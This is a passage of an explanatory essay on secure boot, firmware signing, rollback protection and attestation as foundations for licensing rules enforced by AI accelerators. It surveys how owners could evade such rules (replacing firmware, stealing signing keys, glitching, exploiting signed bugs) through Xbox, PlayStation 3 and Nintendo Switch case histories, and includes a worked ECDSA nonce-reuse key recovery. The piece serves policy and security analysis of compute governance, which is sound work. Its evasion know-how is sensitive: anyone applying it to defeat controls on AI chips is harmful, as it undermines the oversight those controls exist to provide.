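# Secure boot and firmware integrity as the basis for rules enforced by AI chips

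## How a chip checks its firmware, and why its rules depend on that

Secure boot is a start-up process in which a chip runs each piece of code only if that code has a valid digital signature. Makers of phones, game consoles and servers use it to keep out malicious code, and some also use it to stop buyers from running code the maker has not approved. Most of the code it checks is firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls basic functions such as clock speed, memory and links to other chips. In the 2020s, researchers in AI governance began to propose using secure boot to support rules enforced by AI chips. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of these specialised processors, also known as accelerators, and a handful of companies design most of them. A government that wanted to limit such training could ask those companies to build the limit into their chips.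 An on-chip rule is a restriction like this, which the chip itself enforces without reporting to anyone outside.

Under one such rule, the chip counts the work it does, stops when the count reaches a limit, and resumes only after it receives a new licence, a short file signed by a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware version that counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Its sample licence allows a million billion cycles, or a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. After that, a smuggled chip is unusable until someone gets the regulator to sign a new licence.

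An owner who can load different firmware can remove the rule, because counting, comparing and stopping are only instructions, and the chip runs just as well without them. The owner doesn't need to forge a licence, because the new firmware doesn't check for one. Petrie writes that alternative firmware would "circumvent the entire mechanism". An owner could also leave the checks running but make them ineffective. In Petrie's design, the public key that the chip uses to recognise the regulator's signature is stored in the firmware file, so an owner who can alter the file can substitute their own key and issue themselves licences indefinitely.

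The argument for firmware integrity runs as follows:

1. The rule consists of firmware instructions, or of a circuit that firmware can switch off.
2. Whoever chooses the firmware can therefore remove the rule.
3. The owner holds the chip, and usually also the memory from which the chip loads its firmware.
4. So the rule binds the owner only as long as the chip refuses firmware that its maker has not approved.

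This covers more proposals than it may seem to. Current AI chips already contain circuits that count operations and data transfers, which a rule could use to measure compute. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that these counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and that their designers built them for debugging. A hardware counter helps little if the firmware that reads it doesn't have to act on the count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a computing budget that needs regular renewal, with enforcement "embedded in firmware or hardware". The four steps apply in full to the firmware version.

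*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that stands between it and the outside world. The guarantee processor's own firmware can then enforce the rules, so the AI chip's firmware matters less, but the rules still depend on who can replace the guarantee processor's firmware. This is a partial improvement because the proposal calls for an open-source, standardised guarantee processor, and a small public design is easier to audit than a whole accelerator.

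Limits built into a chip's circuitry don't depend on firmware integrity. A chip built with a narrow link to its neighbours keeps that narrow link whatever firmware it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across a chip. Each would check licences independently and perform some necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, with its copy of the public key built into the wiring. Firmware might carry licences to and from the circuits, but the design treats everything outside the circuits as untrusted, so an owner gains nothing by replacing the firmware. Such circuits would take longer to deploy because they can only go into new chips, whereas a firmware rule could reach chips that customers already own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates very roughly that accelerators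 with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

A chip needs intact firmware to enforce its rule, but intact firmware is not enough by itself. Petrie lists evasions that leave the firmware unchanged, so the chip would still pass every firmware check: an owner might use one licence twice, stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, tamper with the wires that feed the meter, or obtain the regulator's private key and sign licences at will.

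### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related numbers, called keys. The manufacturer keeps the signing key secret, because anyone who has it can sign any firmware so that the chip accepts it. The chip stores the verification key, which can be used to check whether a signature belongs to a given message but not to create one.

RSA, an older signature method, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the verification key is the pair 3 and 33, and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 5, the manufacturer raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The chip raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the message. If someone changed the message to 6, the signature would no longer match. Anyone can do the chip's calculation, but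 an attacker has to factor 33 to work out the signing key. That is trivial here, but no known method is practical when the number has several hundred digits.

Firmware is far too long to sign in this way, so the manufacturer instead signs its hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from the whole file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably. The chip computes the hash in the same way and checks the signature against it. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes a scheme with a 256-bit hash and two signatures, one based on elliptic curves and the other on a newer method that should withstand quantum computers. Production chips require both signatures unless a setting in their permanent memory turns the newer one off.

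An owner gains nothing by reading the verification key out of a chip, but one who replaces it can make the chip accept firmware from a new signer. *Caliptra*, a specification by the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance for a security block in data-centre chips, lists the keys that authenticate firmware as needing integrity, and the secret seed of the device's identity as needing both integrity and confidentiality.

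Secure boot also blocks well-meaning outsiders. A regulator or a university cannot write a licensing rule and install it on somebody else's accelerator, because the accelerator would reject the file. Petrie and Aarne conclude that firmware rules would probably need substantial help from the companies that design the chips. They also explain that firmware is more attractive than ordinary software for such rules because owners can easily modify or replace software, but secure boot prevents them from doing the same to firmware.

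### From power-on to running firmware

Every chain of checks has to start with something that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. Its core is the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which is built into the silicon and cannot be changed after manufacture. OpenTitan keeps this code as simple as possible. It does some minimal setup, authenticates the next stage and jumps to it. While the ROM code runs, a memory-protection circuit blocks all other code, so unchecked firmware cannot run.

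The boot ROM first needs a verification key that it can trust. The firmware file usually carries one, but as OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* observes, an attacker can easily sign a file with any key and enclose the matching public key. The chip must therefore check the enclosed key against data stored in the chip itself. This data is kept in fuses, which are bits that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can reset. The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre operators agree on shared hardware designs, requires this anchoring for secure boot. Some chips store the whole key in fuses, while others save space by storing only its hash. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra, for example, sets aside 384 bits for the hash of the manufacturer's public keys. The full key then comes with the firmware, and the ROM hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.

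Next the ROM computes the hash of the firmware and checks the signature. In OpenTitan's scheme, the hash can also include facts about the individual device, such as its identity number or whether it is still in testing, so a manufacturer can sign firmware that runs on only one chip. This matters for on-chip rules because engineers sometimes need firmware without restrictions to diagnose a fault, and a leaked copy would otherwise run on every chip of that model.

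If everything matches, the ROM unlocks the new code and hands control to it. If not, the ROM may try a second stored copy, and if that also fails, the device does not start. Once a stage passes, it checks the next one. *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, compares this chain to a relay race in which each runner has to trust the next with the baton.

Different parties can sign different stages of the boot chain. On an OpenTitan chip, the "Silicon Creator", roughly the manufacturer, signs the first updatable stage, and the current owner signs every later stage with their own keys. This division suits a security chip whose owner wants control. An on-chip rule would have to be in the manufacturer's part of the firmware, and the hardware would have to stop the owner's part from overriding it. Otherwise, the owner could change or bypass the rule even if secure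 boot worked perfectly.

Signature checks also accept old firmware, because signatures do not expire by themselves. Firmware from two years ago still passes, even though it contains every bug that the manufacturer has fixed since. The problem is worse for a licensing rule, because all firmware from before the rule existed is genuine but does not contain the rule. Rollback protection blocks old firmware with a counter that can only increase. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes three parts: fuses that store the lowest acceptable version, a version number inside the signed file, and ROM code that compares the two before any firmware runs. Its threat model is an adversary who controls the whole path by which firmware reaches the chip, much as the owner of an AI chip does.

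The counter has practical limits. Somebody must tell the chip to raise it. Petrie would have factories do this for new chips and ask existing owners to do it when they install the licensing firmware, then prove that they had. If each increase burns a fuse, the counter can be raised only a limited number of times. Caliptra gives its firmware version number 128 bits. It also has a fuse that turns off the version comparison, which is convenient for some buyers but undermines any rule that relies on the comparison. Outsiders can tell whether the comparison is off because the certificates the chip presents to them include the fuse's state.

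Chips also need a way to revoke keys, in case a signing key leaks. OpenTitan chips have four slots for each of their two kinds of verification key, and a slot can be blank, in use or revoked. The manufacturer can mark a leaked key as revoked in all chips it makes after discovering the leak, but OpenTitan acknowledges that this doesn't protect chips made earlier. If a design allows revocation in the field, the command still has to reach the chip. For an AI chip, it has to go through the owner, who may prefer that the leaked key keep working.

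### Refusing and reporting

Secure boot stops bad code from running. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the result, called a measurement, and then starts the next stage whatever the result. Attestation turns these measurements into a statement about which firmware the device is running, signed with an attestation key held inside the device. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) similarly distinguishes integrity that the platform enforces on itself from remote attestation, which lets outsiders verify the device's state.

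A dishonest chip might simply claim to run approved firmware. A common defence, which goes by the name of DICE, ties the attestation keys to the code. The device starts from a secret that is unique to it and computes a new one for every stage:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next stage's code)

Caliptra derives its keys with HMAC, which mixes a secret with other data so that nobody can recover the secret from the result. Altered firmware has a different hash, so it receives a different secret and different keys, and it cannot sign as if it were the approved version. This protection fails if an attacker takes over the boot ROM or reads out the original secret, because the attacker can then compute the approved firmware's keys and sign anything with them.

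An attestation also has to reach a verifier who can interpret it. *Securing the Boot Process* stresses that the report only identifies which programs are running, and the verifier must still judge whether to trust them. This is little trouble for a company that checks its own servers, but a smuggler's chip in an unknown building sends no reports at all. On-chip rules appeal to governments because they should work even when a chip sends no reports, and they rely mainly on secure boot. Attestation helps where the owner wants something in return. For example, Petrie suggests that before granting new licences, a regulator could ask for an attestation that the old ones have been used.

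Real designs tend to combine the two functions. Titan, which Google first designed in 2014, is a small separate chip that sits in a server between the main processor and the memory holding its start-up firmware. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan holds the main processor in reset while Titan's boot ROM verifies Titan's firmware. That firmware then checks the server's start-up code, and the main processor runs its first instruction only after this check. Titan also attests to its own firmware version, so Google can see which machines still run a version with a known flaw. Caliptra does related work inside the larger chip, where its ROM authenticates, measures and starts the first firmware.

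Building the firmware checks into the chip itself makes it harder for an owner to bypass them by tampering with the hardware. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker of reasonable skill can bypass the checks of a separate security chip by inserting a device into the wires between it and the firmware memory. Inserting a device between two parts of the same piece of silicon is much harder. Google has also moved to integrated roots of trust in its newer systems.

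But these systems differ from an AI chip under a government rule mainly in who the attacker is. Google owns the servers, employs the people who can touch them, and controls the signing key, so Titan protects the owner from intruders. With an on-chip rule, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, and the rule protects someone else. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that much of the needed technology is already widely used, including on AI chips, but that designers of the commercial versions did not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the hardware.

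### How the refusal fails

A bug in the boot ROM is the worst case for repair, because the chip cannot replace the code. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about errors in the circuit design, which persist in every device already made. The study also gives some idea of how common mistakes are in this type of code. AI agents searched six bodies of firmware and circuit design from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a third open project for server security, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some of these are missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker has some further means of attack, and 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which an update can replace, so the count does not amount to 64 ways into a finished chip. The number is still sobering for designs whose only purpose is security. In five repeated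 scans with the same model, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once, so there are probably more to find. One can also read the result hopefully, since a bug found before manufacture costs very little to fix.

Even when secure boot works correctly, a chip's owner can break in through a bug in signed firmware. A signature shows where code came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is well written. MacDonald and colleagues cite an earlier flaw in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to give them. The flaw could give access to protected memory, even though the signatures were valid and nothing crashed. The manufacturer can fix such an error by releasing a new version with a higher rollback counter.

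The signing key may also be in the wrong hands even if the chip works perfectly. Petrie considers theft of the key, as well as an employee of the chip maker who builds in a back door or signs a modified version of the firmware. Google keeps the signing key for Titan's firmware in an offline device and requires several people to act together to use it. Such precautions lower the risk from one corrupt insider, but they don't stop a manufacturer that decides, or is ordered, to sign firmware without the rule. For this reason, one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that the rules should change only when enough parties on a pre-agreed list approve.

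Sometimes the check itself is faulty. With Intel's Boot Guard, the computer maker writes a verification key into fuses, and the machine should then start only with firmware from the holder of the signing key. In 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson described a way around it, and *Securing the Boot Process* reports that unsigned firmware then started normally. The cryptography was not at fault, but the check also depends on a lot of ordinary code, which has to fetch the right key, hash the right bytes and act on the result. An update can fix a mistake in that code unless the mistake is in the boot ROM, which cannot be changed.

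The last kind of failure, glitching, needs no bug. An attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock, reset line or circuitry for an instant so that it makes an error, such as skipping the signature check. Designers defend against this with redundancy. OpenTitan's early code tests important values twice, and it represents "true" and "false" by two numbers that differ in eight bits, whereas 1 and 0 differ in only one, so a single flipped bit cannot turn false into true. Caliptra's threat model includes glitching from outside the package but excludes attacks that open the package. That exclusion is reasonable for a chip in a cloud company's own data centre, but less so for one that its owner can take to a laboratory.

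### Repair and scale

Unlike most owners, one who plans to evade a licence may want to keep a firmware flaw, and can do so by leaving the old firmware in place. Petrie notes that a single vulnerable release stays usable indefinitely on chips whose last update came before the fix. A patch therefore protects the rule only if something forces the owner to install it. CNAS proposes a security module that would block the chip unless its firmware is up to date, and a regulator could withhold licences until an attestation shows the higher counter. Both measures work only on chips that still obey their firmware checks, so they fail if the owner has already used the flaw to remove the module or the licence requirement.

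Removing the rule from one accelerator is of little use to someone who wants to train a large model, so Petrie gives priority to scalable attacks, which an attacker can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. The cost of unlocking *N* chips is roughly *F* + *cN*, where *F* is the one-time cost of finding a method and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. In an invented example, a bug in signed firmware costs $2 million to find and nothing to repeat, so unlocking 10,000 chips costs $2 million, or $200 each. A glitching method that costs only $200,000 to develop but takes $5,000 of bench work per chip would cost $50.2 million for the same number, or $5,020 each. Like the bug, a leaked signing key can be used on more chips at no extra cost, however much it cost to obtain.

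A physical attack on one chip can make it cheaper to attack others. A laboratory might open one chip, copy its boot ROM and find a bug that can be exploited on all the others through an ordinary cable. It might also extract a secret that the manufacturer put into every unit. Petrie therefore wants any secrets on a chip to be unique to that chip or, better still, wants the chip to hold no secrets, since a chip that only verifies signatures doesn't need any.

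High cost alone may not stop an attack either. Petrie's main case is a covert project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and the $50 million in the example is five per cent of that budget. The chance of discovery may deter such a project. A tamper-evident chip shows that somebody has interfered with it, and CNAS thinks this could be enough security where inspectors can visit from time to time. If an owner has altered one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 will include at least one altered chip about 96 per cent of the time. Sampling doesn't work if the owner hides the chips or refuses to let inspectors in. In that case the chip also has to be tamper-resistant, able to withstand the attack or to disable itself permanently before the attack succeeds.

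## Game consoles from 2001 to 2011

Much like the owner of an AI chip under a licensing rule, someone who buys a game console holds the device, can open it, and may want to run software that the maker has not approved. Steil (2005) explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that Microsoft sold the Xbox at a subsidised price and earned its money on games. It therefore wanted to keep out copied games, unlicensed programs and Linux, the free operating system that would have turned the console into a cheap PC.

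Consoles are an imperfect parallel for AI chips. Many of the people who attacked consoles were hobbyists and students with little money, and the record is so detailed because they published what they found. A covert project would publish nothing and could pay for better equipment. Console makers also had leverage over owners, who needed updates to play new games and go online, whereas a smuggler may need nothing more from the chipmaker.

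### The original Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in late 2001. It was largely a PC, with an Intel processor and a cut-down Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) stored in rewritable memory. Its boot ROM held only 512 bytes and sat in a support chip next to the processor. The ROM decrypted the next piece of code with a secret 128-bit key, compared the last four bytes of the result with a fixed value, and ran the code if they matched. That code checked the kernel, and the kernel checked the digital signature on each game.

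A custom processor with the ROM inside it would have cost much more, so the secret had to cross the wires between two chips each time the console started. Steil reports that a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers believed nobody could read wires that fast. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, read them using a small circuit board he built to tap the wires. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) explains that he chose this over opening the chip, which would have required an electron microscope. Commercial analysers for this kind of bus cost more than $25,000. His board took three weeks of spare time and cost about $50, not counting the programmable-chip board he already had from his thesis work. He dated his memo 26 May 2002, about half a year after the launch.

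The discovery did so much damage because the Xbox used one key both to encrypt code and to decrypt it, so anyone who read the key could prepare code that the ROM would accept. Every Xbox contained the same key, so reading it from one console was enough for all of them. Huang recommended a digital signature instead. The key that verifies a signature cannot be used to create one, so an eavesdropper could still have read the operating system and searched it for weaknesses, but could not have made the ROM accept new code. However, Huang doubted that the code for checking a signature would fit into 512 bytes.

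After Huang published, others noticed that the ROM checked only the last four bytes of the decrypted code. Microsoft had assumed that a change anywhere in the encrypted code would garble everything after it, including those bytes. Some ciphers work this way, but the Xbox used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could change the middle of the file and leave the end intact. When Huang copied the console's rewritable memory, he found an older version of the ROM code that Microsoft had left there by mistake. That version used a suitable cipher, and Steil infers that somebody swapped the ciphers without understanding the difference. Companies soon sold "modchips", small add-on chips that supplied altered firmware. The simplest relied on a feature, used in Microsoft's own factories, that made the console load its firmware from an external chip whenever the internal memory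 seemed empty.

Microsoft threw away thousands of finished support chips and made new ones with a different key and an added hash. About two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, members of the Xbox Linux Project, to which Steil belonged, extracted the new secret. They used a compatibility feature left over from 1980s PCs that made the processor start from ordinary memory instead of the ROM. Microsoft had also built the hash from a cipher that standard textbooks warn against using in this way, so an attacker could flip two particular bits without changing the hash.

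The revised ROM kept an older vulnerability. When a check failed, the ROM was supposed to switch itself off and halt the processor by running past the last memory address. AMD processors, which Microsoft had used in early development systems, stop at that point, but Intel processors continue from address zero, where an attacker could have placed code. Microsoft had switched from AMD to Intel and apparently never repeated the test. It did not replace the chips a second time, which Steil attributes to cost.

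Other attackers looked for bugs in signed software rather than attacking the ROM. Several games mishandled altered saved-game files, and every game ran with full control of the machine. The Xbox Linux Project combined these flaws with a bug in how the console's menu program read its fonts, which allowed Linux to start without changing the hardware. Microsoft fixed the menu program, but owners copied the old version back. Microsoft then blacklisted the old version, and owners switched to another signed program with the same bug. After Microsoft blacklisted that one too, owners used a third, an update tool on the disc of every game with online play. Microsoft couldn't block the tool without breaking those games.

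A chip maker could face the same problem with an on-chip rule. Rollback protection relies on the maker being able to retire old signed code, which is harder when paying customers depend on that code.

### The Xbox 360

Microsoft corrected most of these mistakes in the Xbox 360, released in 2005. The boot ROM was now inside the processor and checked an RSA signature on the next boot stage. The processor encrypted its main memory with keys that changed at every start, so tapping the wires to the memory revealed little. Fuses let Microsoft revoke old boot code. All games ran with limited privileges under a hypervisor, a small program that controlled access to memory and allowed only signed code to run.

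Anonymous Hacker (2007), in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, traces the first serious flaw to an update, the kernel version of 31 October 2006. A game requests a service from the hypervisor by number, and the hypervisor must check that the number is in the permitted range. The faulty version checked only the lower half of a 64-bit number but used the whole number to find the service. By choosing a suitable upper half, an attacker could make the hypervisor use a list of services in unprotected memory and run any code with full privileges. The finder had a working demonstration after 16 days. Microsoft released a patch on 9 January 2007, six days after receiving the details, and the finder published them on 28 February.

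The bug was in code that Microsoft could replace, so this repair worked far better than those on the original Xbox. But two kernel versions with valid Microsoft signatures still contained the bug. According to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, every known way of running unsigned code on the console up to 2011 depended on loading one of them. Microsoft eventually added the hashes of both versions to a later boot stage, which stopped the start-up if it found either one. This blocked the known methods on consoles with that stage, and Free60 knew of no similar flaw in newer hypervisors.

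In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli released the Reset Glitch Hack, which needed no bug in the software. A signal on a processor's reset line normally restarts the processor. GliGli and a colleague found that a very short pulse, sent while the processor was running unusually slowly, made it execute some instructions wrongly instead of restarting. They timed the pulse for the moment when one boot stage compared the hash of the next stage with the stored value. The processor then treated the hashes as matching, and the console ran code that should have failed the check. The hash and the signature scheme were both sound, but the console relied on a single comparison. OpenTitan defends against this kind of attack by testing important values twice.

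The glitch worked about one time in four, so the attackers had the console restart itself until the glitch succeeded. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) reported that startup could take a few minutes and that the method worked on all models, including the newer slim ones that had resisted earlier attacks. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter for an AI accelerator that runs for weeks between restarts.

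Free60 called the hack unpatchable on the slim models because the vulnerable boot stage did not check the revocation fuses. Microsoft could sign a better version of that stage, but the console would still accept the old one. The older models were easier to defend. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* describes an update that split their boot stage in two, as on the slim models, which forced attackers to use a slower and less reliable method.

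That setback for the attackers lasted almost six years, until hobbyists found ways to make the glitch reliable again. Some attackers targeted the fuse check itself, which let them load boot code that Microsoft had already blacklisted. A later version, RGH3, removed the need for an added chip by using a small controller inside the console to send the pulse. The cost of attacking each unit can therefore fall long after the maker has stopped changing the hardware.

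Someone still had to modify each console individually, and Microsoft had sold more than 40 million of them. The need for manual work protects a games business fairly well, because most customers won't solder. It offers less protection against a project that needs 10,000 accelerators. If a comparable modification took a technician two hours per board, 10,000 boards would take 20,000 hours, or about ten person-years. An AI chip may be much harder to glitch than a console from 2005, but the manual work alone is not prohibitive at that scale. Microsoft made its next console, the Xbox One, more resistant to glitches. Schneier notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that attackers could no longer use the reset line and that a voltage glitch broke the console only after more than a decade.

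### The PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 on 11 November 2006 with signed and encrypted software, a hypervisor, fuses and an isolated processor core for the most sensitive checks. The console also let owners install Linux through a menu option called "Install Other OS". Linux ran under the hypervisor with only limited access to the graphics hardware. Sony left the option out of the slimmer model it released in September 2009.

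George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, then attacked the older model from inside Linux, using a glitch to disturb the console's memory and gain access to the hypervisor. On 28 March 2010, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update would remove the Linux option from older consoles on 1 April, citing security concerns. OSnews' *Sony Does 180 Removes Other OS* (2010) pointed out that Sony had promised only weeks earlier to keep the option. Owners who refused the update would lose online play and any new games or films that required the new version.

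Later in 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak gave owners control of the console's operating system. They could then play copied games without breaking the hypervisor, because it left the operating system to decide which games could run. After Sony fixed the bug, attackers used a leaked repair-shop program and its authentication keys to put consoles into service mode and reinstall the old firmware. As with the Xbox's factory feature, outsiders used a bypass that the manufacturer's own staff needed.

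On 29 December 2010, at a hacker conference in Berlin, the group fail0verflow presented a much deeper failure. *Console Hacking 2010*, a set of slides by four of its members (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), lists which boot stages Sony could repair. Sony could neither update nor revoke the two loaders at the root of the boot chain. It could issue new versions of five other stages but could not revoke the old ones.

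In one of those five, the code that copied the list of revoked programs into protected memory used the length stated in the list without checking it. The group exploited this bug to get several decryption keys, which let it read Sony's code but not sign its own. It got the signing keys because of a mistake made in Sony's offices.

### A private key from two signatures

Sony used ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. To sign a file, the manufacturer needs its private key *k*, the file's hash *e*, and a random number *m*, which it must keep secret and use only once. A public calculation on the curve turns *m* into another number, *R*. Anyone can compute *R* from *m*, but nobody has a practical way of going back from *R* to *m*. The manufacturer then computes

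S = (e + kR) / m

and publishes *R* and *S* as the signature. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number *N*, so dividing by *m* means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by *m*.

An outsider who sees one signature knows *e*, *R* and *S* but neither *k* nor *m*, and one equation cannot settle two unknowns. A second signature adds an equation, but it also adds another unknown if the manufacturer has chosen a new *m*. Sony used the same *m* again. Since *R* depends only on *m*, it stayed the same too, and two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns:

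S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *kR*:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m

and therefore

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

With *m* known, either of the original equations gives the private key:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

This takes little work, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose *N* is 19, the private key is 7 and the repeated value *m* is 3, which gives *R* = 10 on a small textbook curve. The manufacturer signs two files whose hashes are 11 and 5.

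- For the first file, e₁ + kR is 11 + 70 = 81, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 19. *S₁* is 8, because 3 × 8 = 24 also leaves 5.
- For the second, e₂ + kR is 5 + 70 = 75, which leaves 18. *S₂* is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18.

The published signatures are (10, 8) and (10, 6). The attacker sees 10 in both and knows that the manufacturer has repeated *m*. The hashes differ by 6 and the *S* values by 2, so *m* is 6 / 2 = 3, and mS₁ − e₁ is 24 − 11 = 13. The private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 13 when multiplied by 10 and divided by 19. That number is 7, since 7 × 10 = 70 = 3 × 19 + 13.

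The real numbers are far longer, but the algebra is the same. In a comment on the Slashdot news item *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (ReportedlyWorking, 2010), marcan wrote that computing the private key takes milliseconds. Four days after the talk, Hotz published the console's root key, which let anyone sign code as if they were Sony (SiliconANGLE, *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3*, 2011).

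In marcan's view, the console's signature check was fine, and the error was in the program Sony used to produce signatures. He thought Sony could correct the program and choose a new key, but doubted this would help much, because owners could still go back to older firmware. The slides likewise describe the chain of trust as already broken on every console sold, a total that bushing and colleagues put at more than 35 million. The attack was fully scalable, unlike the Reset Glitch Hack.

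The case also shows that guarding a signing key is not enough. Google protects Titan's key with an offline device that several people must operate together. That precaution would not have helped Sony, because the software it released in effect disclosed the key. A simple comparison of the finished signatures before release would have revealed the repeated *R*. An auditor of an on-chip rule would therefore have to examine the manufacturer's signing program and its source of random numbers as well as the chip.

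Other companies have since made the same mistake. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a 2023 study from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the firm CryptoExperts, examined about 313,000 certificates made by Cisco's security devices and found repeated random values in roughly 26 per cent of them. The consequences were different because those certificates identify individual devices and do not approve firmware, but repeating a value under the same key exposes that key in the same way.

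### Linux and the motive to attack

The PlayStation 3 went four years without a complete break. Members of fail0verflow believe it lasted that long because it allowed Linux. On Slashdot, marcan called the option "a great way to keep the hackers happy" and said he had yet to meet a capable attacker who was working on the console before Sony began to withdraw Linux support. In the group's slides, the PlayStation 3's time is 12 months, counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux, which is about as long as the Xbox 360 lasted by the same list. Steil made a similar argument in 2005. He reported that no Linux hackers attacked the PlayStation 2, on which Sony officially supported Linux, whereas on the Xbox they worked with people who wanted to copy games.

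The quality of the PlayStation 3's security supports this explanation. Fail0verflow thought the console was much worse designed than the Xbox 360, and marcan specifically praised the 360's revocation and encrypted memory. If weak security lasts three years and then fails within about one, it is reasonable to suspect that few skilled people were trying to break it before. However, this judgement of the design comes from people who had just broken it and who wanted console makers to allow Linux.

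One Slashdot reader rejected the explanation and said that people had always wanted free games and full use of the graphics hardware. The slides list a graphics exploit from the years when the console supported Linux, though marcan dismissed it as minor. The reader thought the console had held out because its first defences withstood methods that worked on its rivals, and that the rest fell quickly once PSJailbreak got past them. Piracy on the PlayStation 2 also supports the reader's view, since modchips let people play copied games on it even though Linux users had no quarrel with Sony.

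Hotz began his attack after Sony had dropped Linux from the slim model, which fits the idea that closing the console provoked people. But he worked from inside Linux on an older machine, so the permission that was supposed to keep attackers content also gave one of them a way in. When Sony removed the option, it closed that route but angered the people best able to find another. Nobody can separate these two effects with evidence from a single console.

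The modest version of the claim, that permission delayed the hobbyists, is probably true, though nobody can tell how long the delay was. This matters for AI chips because people with other aims can use what hobbyists publish. Steil's group tried to release its Xbox findings in a form that would let people run Linux but not copied games, and it expected others to get round the restriction eventually. An on-chip rule that hinders university laboratories and small companies would give many capable people a reason to look for flaws, and smugglers could use any flaws found without doing the research themselves. A narrow rule would give laboratories and companies less reason to look, but a buyer who wants the chips for exactly the training run it forbids would still want to get round it.

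## Permanent flaws in phone and Nintendo Switch boot code, 2007 to 2019

Microsoft could patch the Xbox 360's hypervisor bug within days because an update could rewrite the faulty code. An update can't rewrite boot ROM, so a bug there stays in every unit already sold, and the maker can fix it only in units it has yet to produce. Rollback protection doesn't help because the boot ROM itself compares the version numbers, and an attacker who controls the ROM can skip that check and every other one.

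Boot ROMs are short, but in phones and consoles they usually include a recovery mode that accepts replacement firmware over a USB cable if the stored copy is damaged. The ROM therefore needs a USB driver, which has to handle whatever the connected computer sends before the ROM has a complete file whose signature it can check. The two best-known boot ROM flaws, Fusée Gelée in the Nintendo Switch and checkm8 in the iPhone, were both in this kind of USB code.

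### Fusée Gelée

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with a Tegra X1, a mobile chip that Nvidia had introduced two years earlier. On 23 April 2018, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* reported that Kate Temkin, a member of the hacking project ReSwitched, had released code that ran unofficial software on the console.

The error was a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of programming mistake. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) explains that a computer can ask a USB device for its status and say how long an answer it will accept. The answer should be two bytes long, but in one branch of the code the ROM used the length the computer had asked for, up to 65,535 bytes, and copied that much data into a space far too small for it. The excess overwrote the part of memory that stores where the processor should continue after finishing a task,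 so an attacker could decide what the processor ran next.

Recovery mode required a signature on the code it received, but the ROM checked the signature only after storing all the incoming data, so the attacker's code was already in memory when the overflow happened. The ROM also lacked defences that are standard in larger programs, such as a marker value that shows when something has overwritten this part of memory, so a single mistake was enough to let the attacker's code run. Temkin supposes that Nvidia left these defences out to save space and keep the code simple, which is normally good practice in a boot ROM.

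An attacker needed a USB cable and physical access to the console, and had to repeat the attack every time the console started. The attacker gained control before the ROM had locked anything, and so could run any code with the highest privileges and read the keys stored in the fuses. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* adds that Nintendo's software could not detect the attack as long as the attacker left the internal storage untouched.

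For an on-chip rule, losing the keys would be as serious as losing control of the chip, because the owner could forge attestations and a regulator who relied on them would see nothing wrong.

Several groups had found the flaw independently. Fail0verflow called it obvious. It had given Google, whose Android system runs on many Tegra devices, 90 days' notice before publishing, but somebody else leaked the bug two days before the deadline. Temkin had planned to wait until 15 June, but reported that a group called Team-Xecuter was preparing to sell what seemed to be the same or an equivalent exploit. So the console's security could have failed at about the same time even if none of the researchers had published.

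### What the makers could repair

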